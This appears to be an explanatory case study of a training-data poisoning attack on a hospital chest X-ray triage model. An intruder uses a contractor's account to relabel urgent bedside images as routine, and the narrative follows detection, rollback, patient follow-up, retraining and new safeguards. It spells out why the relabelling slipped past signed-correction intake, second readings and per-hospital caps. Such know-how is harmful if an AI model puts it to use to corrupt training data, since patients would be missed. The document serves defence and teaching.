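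On 15 July a radiologist finds a collapsed lung near the bottom of the reading list and reports it. The hospital's security lead sees that version 13 gave a score of 0.81 and version 14 gave 0.22, and calls the manufacturer. By then the 10 hospitals have taken about 12,300 X-rays, and radiologists have found 616 urgent cases.

| Urgent X-rays | Ranked high by version 13 | Of these, ranked low by version 14 |
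|---|---|---|
| Bedside | 28 | 9 (32%) |
| All others | 527 | 10 (2%) |

Overall, version 13 ranked 90% of the urgent cases high and version 14 ranked 88% high, a drop that would not have raised concern by itself. If the intruder had planted a backdoor instead, the two versions would probably have agreed on all of these images.

The engineers save version 14 and its logs, then return the 10 hospitals to version 13 that afternoon. The other 190 never received version 14. Nobody knows yet whether version 13 is sound, so all 200 hospitals move every bedside X-ray to the top of the list regardless of its score. That is about seven images a day at an average hospital.

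The engineers compare the training labels for the two versions to trace the cause. They find 1,260 old images whose label changed from urgent to routine, and 1,200 of these are bedside X-rays from one hospital with a large intensive-care unit. The hospital hasn't adopted a new guideline that would explain the changes. According to its logs, a contractor's account made them in May, while the contractor was on leave. Radiologists re-read 100 of the images and judge 96 urgent.

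The manufacturer's intake program had accepted the changes as corrections because the hospital's system had signed them. The second readings missed them because the sample included only new images. The cap on each hospital's share didn't help either, because this hospital supplied 5% of all images but 1,500 of the 2,500 urgent bedside X-rays.

The intruder first used the account on 20 February, eight days before the manufacturer closed the training set for version 13, so the engineers check that hospital's images and labels in version 13 against signed copies from January. They find no unexplained changes. If they had found any, they would have gone back to version 12. The hospital closes the account and warns two other companies that train models on its archive.

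Meanwhile, staff at the 10 hospitals review all 71 urgent cases that version 14 ranked low, including 52 that version 13 also ranked low. Doctors find that three patients waited long enough to need a follow-up examination, and they tell those patients why. The manufacturer reports the withdrawal to the FDA within 10 working days and describes the tampering in the text of the report because the form has no category for it.

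The engineers restore the January labels, leave out everything the compromised hospital has sent since, and retrain without using version 14's parameters. They keep the hospital's earlier data because deleting all of its data would remove 60% of the urgent bedside examples, and the model might then do worse on the same patients the attack had harmed. They also obtain 200 more urgent bedside X-rays from outside hospitals for testing. Version 13 catches 180 of these, and the new version catches 182.

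The new version runs in shadow mode at the first 10 hospitals from 3 August and takes over there two weeks later. By 31 August all 200 hospitals have it, and bedside X-rays return to their normal places on the reading list. The manufacturer now requires a second reading before it accepts changes to old labels, and it limits each hospital's share of the whole training set and of every important type of image. It asks the FDA whether the larger test set and the new limits require a change to the authorised plan.
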